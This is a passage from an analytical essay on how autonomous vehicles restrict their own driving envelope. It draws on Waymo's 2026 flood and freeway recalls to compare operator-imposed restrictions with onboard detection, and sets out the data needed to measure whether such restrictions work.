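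Waymo restricted all 3,791 recalled vehicles the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude additional times and places where a car was more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. Waymo narrowed the permitted domain for every car at once, regardless of their sensor readings, whereas Colwell's supervisor would narrow it for one car according to that car's health. NHTSA's letter listed the restriction as an interim remedy, and in May Waymo was still developing a permanent one.

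### Floods after the restriction

On 20 May, more than two inches (5 centimetres) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo said, in a statement quoted by CBT News, that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". Both accounts can be true if the car stopped in the water.

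Waymo told AJC that the flood measures from its recall were already in place, but that the flooding came before any flash flood advisory. Waymo's weather monitoring also uses inputs other than Weather Service alerts, but those evidently did not keep the car off the road. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main. A restriction based on the weather forecast would not help in that case, so the car would have to recognise the danger itself.

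An AJC videographer, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in another Waymo car that afternoon. It got stuck three times, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. Knudsen said it first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. Pulling over is an ordinary minimal risk manoeuvre, but here it took the car from one flood risk to another. A supervisor that reacts to floods has to check for water at the stopping place as well as on the road.

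It is hard to judge whether the restriction worked as Waymo intended. The company aimed it at faster roads, so it was not meant for the car park, and the published accounts do not give the speed limit of the road where the empty car got stuck. Still, the accounts show that a restriction based on one accident left cars exposed to similar dangers.

Waymo then resorted to stopping the service. It paused Dallas and Houston before forecast storms had arrived, according to *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tomolia, 2026). Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* adds Nashville, Austin and San Antonio. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, called a pause the responsible short-term choice in Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, but said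 a taxi service must eventually work in bad weather because the rest of the world does.

The next well-documented test came in San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). One car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Another stood disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*).

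The car on Oak Street stopped, which is roughly what the car in San Antonio should have done to avoid being lost, but it stayed in the passable lane and caused a traffic jam. A better response would have been to stop and then move out of that lane. The reports do not establish whether the car on Bayshore Boulevard had driven into the water, or whether Waymo had installed its permanent flood remedy by November. Because that remedy may have been in place, these incidents can't be attributed to shortcomings in the April restriction alone.

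Reducing the fleet probably made incidents less likely, since half as many cars should encounter water about half as often, but it didn't make any remaining car safer. Waymo's app told riders that cars would return once road conditions had improved and the forecast looked clear, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). That condition was sensible because it requires evidence about the roads themselves, not only the end of an official alert.

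### Three restrictions on freeway driving

Waymo restricted its cars' use of freeways (motorways) in April, May and November 2026, each time after cars had entered closed roads or lanes.

| Restriction began | What led to it | When it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 April | Six cars entered closed construction zones in Phoenix | After new measures for closures; no date given | Seven cars entered construction lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May |
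| About 19 May | The seven Bay Area entries, among other events | From 25 June | Eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November |
| Mid-November | The autumn incidents and a ban by California | Still in force on 20 November | Not yet known |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the details of the spring incidents. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs at closed ramps and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognise and respond to closures. The report does not specify which freeways the restriction covered.

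In the Bay Area, the cars passed between cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to software that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These cars were already on the freeway, so better recognition of closed ramps might not have helped. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up amid construction signs and flashing lights (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

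Waymo then took its cars off all US freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving nine days later. As part of the remedy, the car now tightens its operational envelope by slowing down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered one.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, three more on 9 November, and a second freeway recall, of 4,488 vehicles. In one case a car tried to get around a police roadblock and briefly drove on the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard and banned it. Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide. On 20 November the company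 was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents. Lower speeds in construction zones may have helped prevent them, but the accounts do not give the cars' speeds. Eleven incidents without a collision are also consistent with a true risk of up to about one collision in four.

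A freeway ban keeps cars out of closed freeway lanes entirely, so the weeks without incidents between May and June are not evidence that the software had improved. The software's handling of closed lanes is tested when the operator lifts the ban. Waymo lifted it twice, and both times its cars later entered closed lanes again. Its recall over stopped school buses may be following the same pattern. NHTSA is examining nearly 3,000 vehicles because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

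### Onboard detection and restriction by the operator

Waymo's record can be used to compare limits that a car sets for itself with limits that an operator imposes on it. It is not a direct test of how cars respond to degraded perception, because the San Antonio car detected the water and the freeway incidents were at least partly errors of judgement.

An operator's restriction works even when the car fails to detect its own mistake. If a network classifies a coned-off freeway lane as open with high confidence, the onboard monitor may not intervene, but the error can do no harm if the route avoids freeways. The operator can also use information that the car lacks, such as a weather forecast or a report from another city. Operator restrictions are therefore one of the few protections against the confident errors that neither health monitors nor uncertainty estimates reliably detect.

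Restrictions set by the operator are slow and coarse, though. The operator needs a forecast, an alert or a previous incident, and in Atlanta the water came first. Cars already on the road when the service pauses must rely on their own perception to get somewhere safe. Restrictions can also greatly reduce availability, as when Waymo's passengers had no freeway trips for 37 days, from 19 May to 25 June. The freeway ban also moves some of the risk to city streets, which have more pedestrians and junctions and where trips take longer. A 20-kilometre journey takes 12 minutes at 100 km/h but 30 minutes at 40 km/h.

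A car that detects a flood and chooses the right response can restrict itself within seconds, and only on the affected street. Tesla's crashes are mainly failures of detection and warning, while in San Antonio the response was wrong. Onboard caution can also end too early. In a crash on 8 May, a Waymo car first stopped at the signal of an officer directing traffic. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction, according to AutoSpies. As with the deer in the Apollo simulation, the danger was still there but out of view. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.

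The two kinds of restriction could support each other. When one car reaches deep water or enters a closed lane, the operator could close that stretch of road to the others within seconds. Seven cars entered construction lanes on 18 May. It is not clear from Waymo's report whether they did so at the same place, but if they did, closing the road there after the first entry might have kept out the other six. The first car would still have to rely on its own perception.

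### The missing denominator

Estimating how well any of these restrictions work requires dividing the number of failures by the number of occasions on which they could have occurred. Companies publish at most part of that information. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figure of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had one about every 2.1 million miles.

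These averages combine all driving conditions. Suppose 1% of the miles are in poor visibility and crashes are ten times as frequent there. The overall crash rate would be only 9% higher than if those miles were as safe as the rest, so a fleet can have an excellent average and still be dangerous in fog. The data NHTSA has requested in its letter will not be enough to calculate a separate crash rate for poor visibility, because the monthly mileage totals are broken down by driving mode and vehicle model but not by visibility.

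Waymo's freeway figures have the same problem, because the recall reports give no freeway mileage. Its cars had 13 reported entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per mile fell by 58% if they drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn period as in the spring one, but rose by 69% if they drove half as many. The first restriction also removed an unknown share of the spring driving, and the two counts may use different definitions of an incident.

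Mileage alone would not be enough, because successful restrictions also leave no public trace. For each time the envelope tightened, a useful record would include:

- the time, the place and the signal that prompted the change
- the detection range that the supervisor assumed, and the range that engineers reconstructed afterwards
- the car's speed before and after, how hard it braked, and how close the traffic behind came
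- what happened next, even if it was nothing, and when the supervisor relaxed the limit

Engineers could reconstruct the range from the distances at which the network first detected mapped road signs. This would also expose degradations the supervisor missed, which leave no entry in its log, but the company would have to check a random sample of ordinary drives, including those with no alarm.

Evaluating an operator's restrictions requires a similar record of places. Suppose Waymo closes 200 stretches of road in a storm and 20 of them flood, while 5 of the stretches it leaves open also flood. Its closures covered 80% of the flooded stretches, and 90% of the closures were unnecessary. These percentages don't measure how many cars the closures kept out of the water. If 40 cars would have reached the closed floods and 36 of them would have stopped by themselves, the closures prevented four entries.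 Estimating those two numbers requires records of the trips Waymo cancelled or rerouted, and of how often its cars stop correctly at water when no restriction applies.

The best comparison would assign tighter limits at random to some cars and not to others, on the same roads and in the same weather. Both groups would need limits that the company already considers safe. The comparison would take a long time because crashes are rare. If poor visibility causes one crash per million kilometres and the tighter limits halve that rate, each group needs about 45 million kilometres of driving in poor visibility for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

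A company could get a partial answer much sooner by measuring how many kilometres each group drives too fast to stop within the reconstructed detection range. The tighter limits should reduce the number of such kilometres if the supervisor detects the degradation and the car keeps to them, whether or not a pedestrian or a stationary car is in the way.
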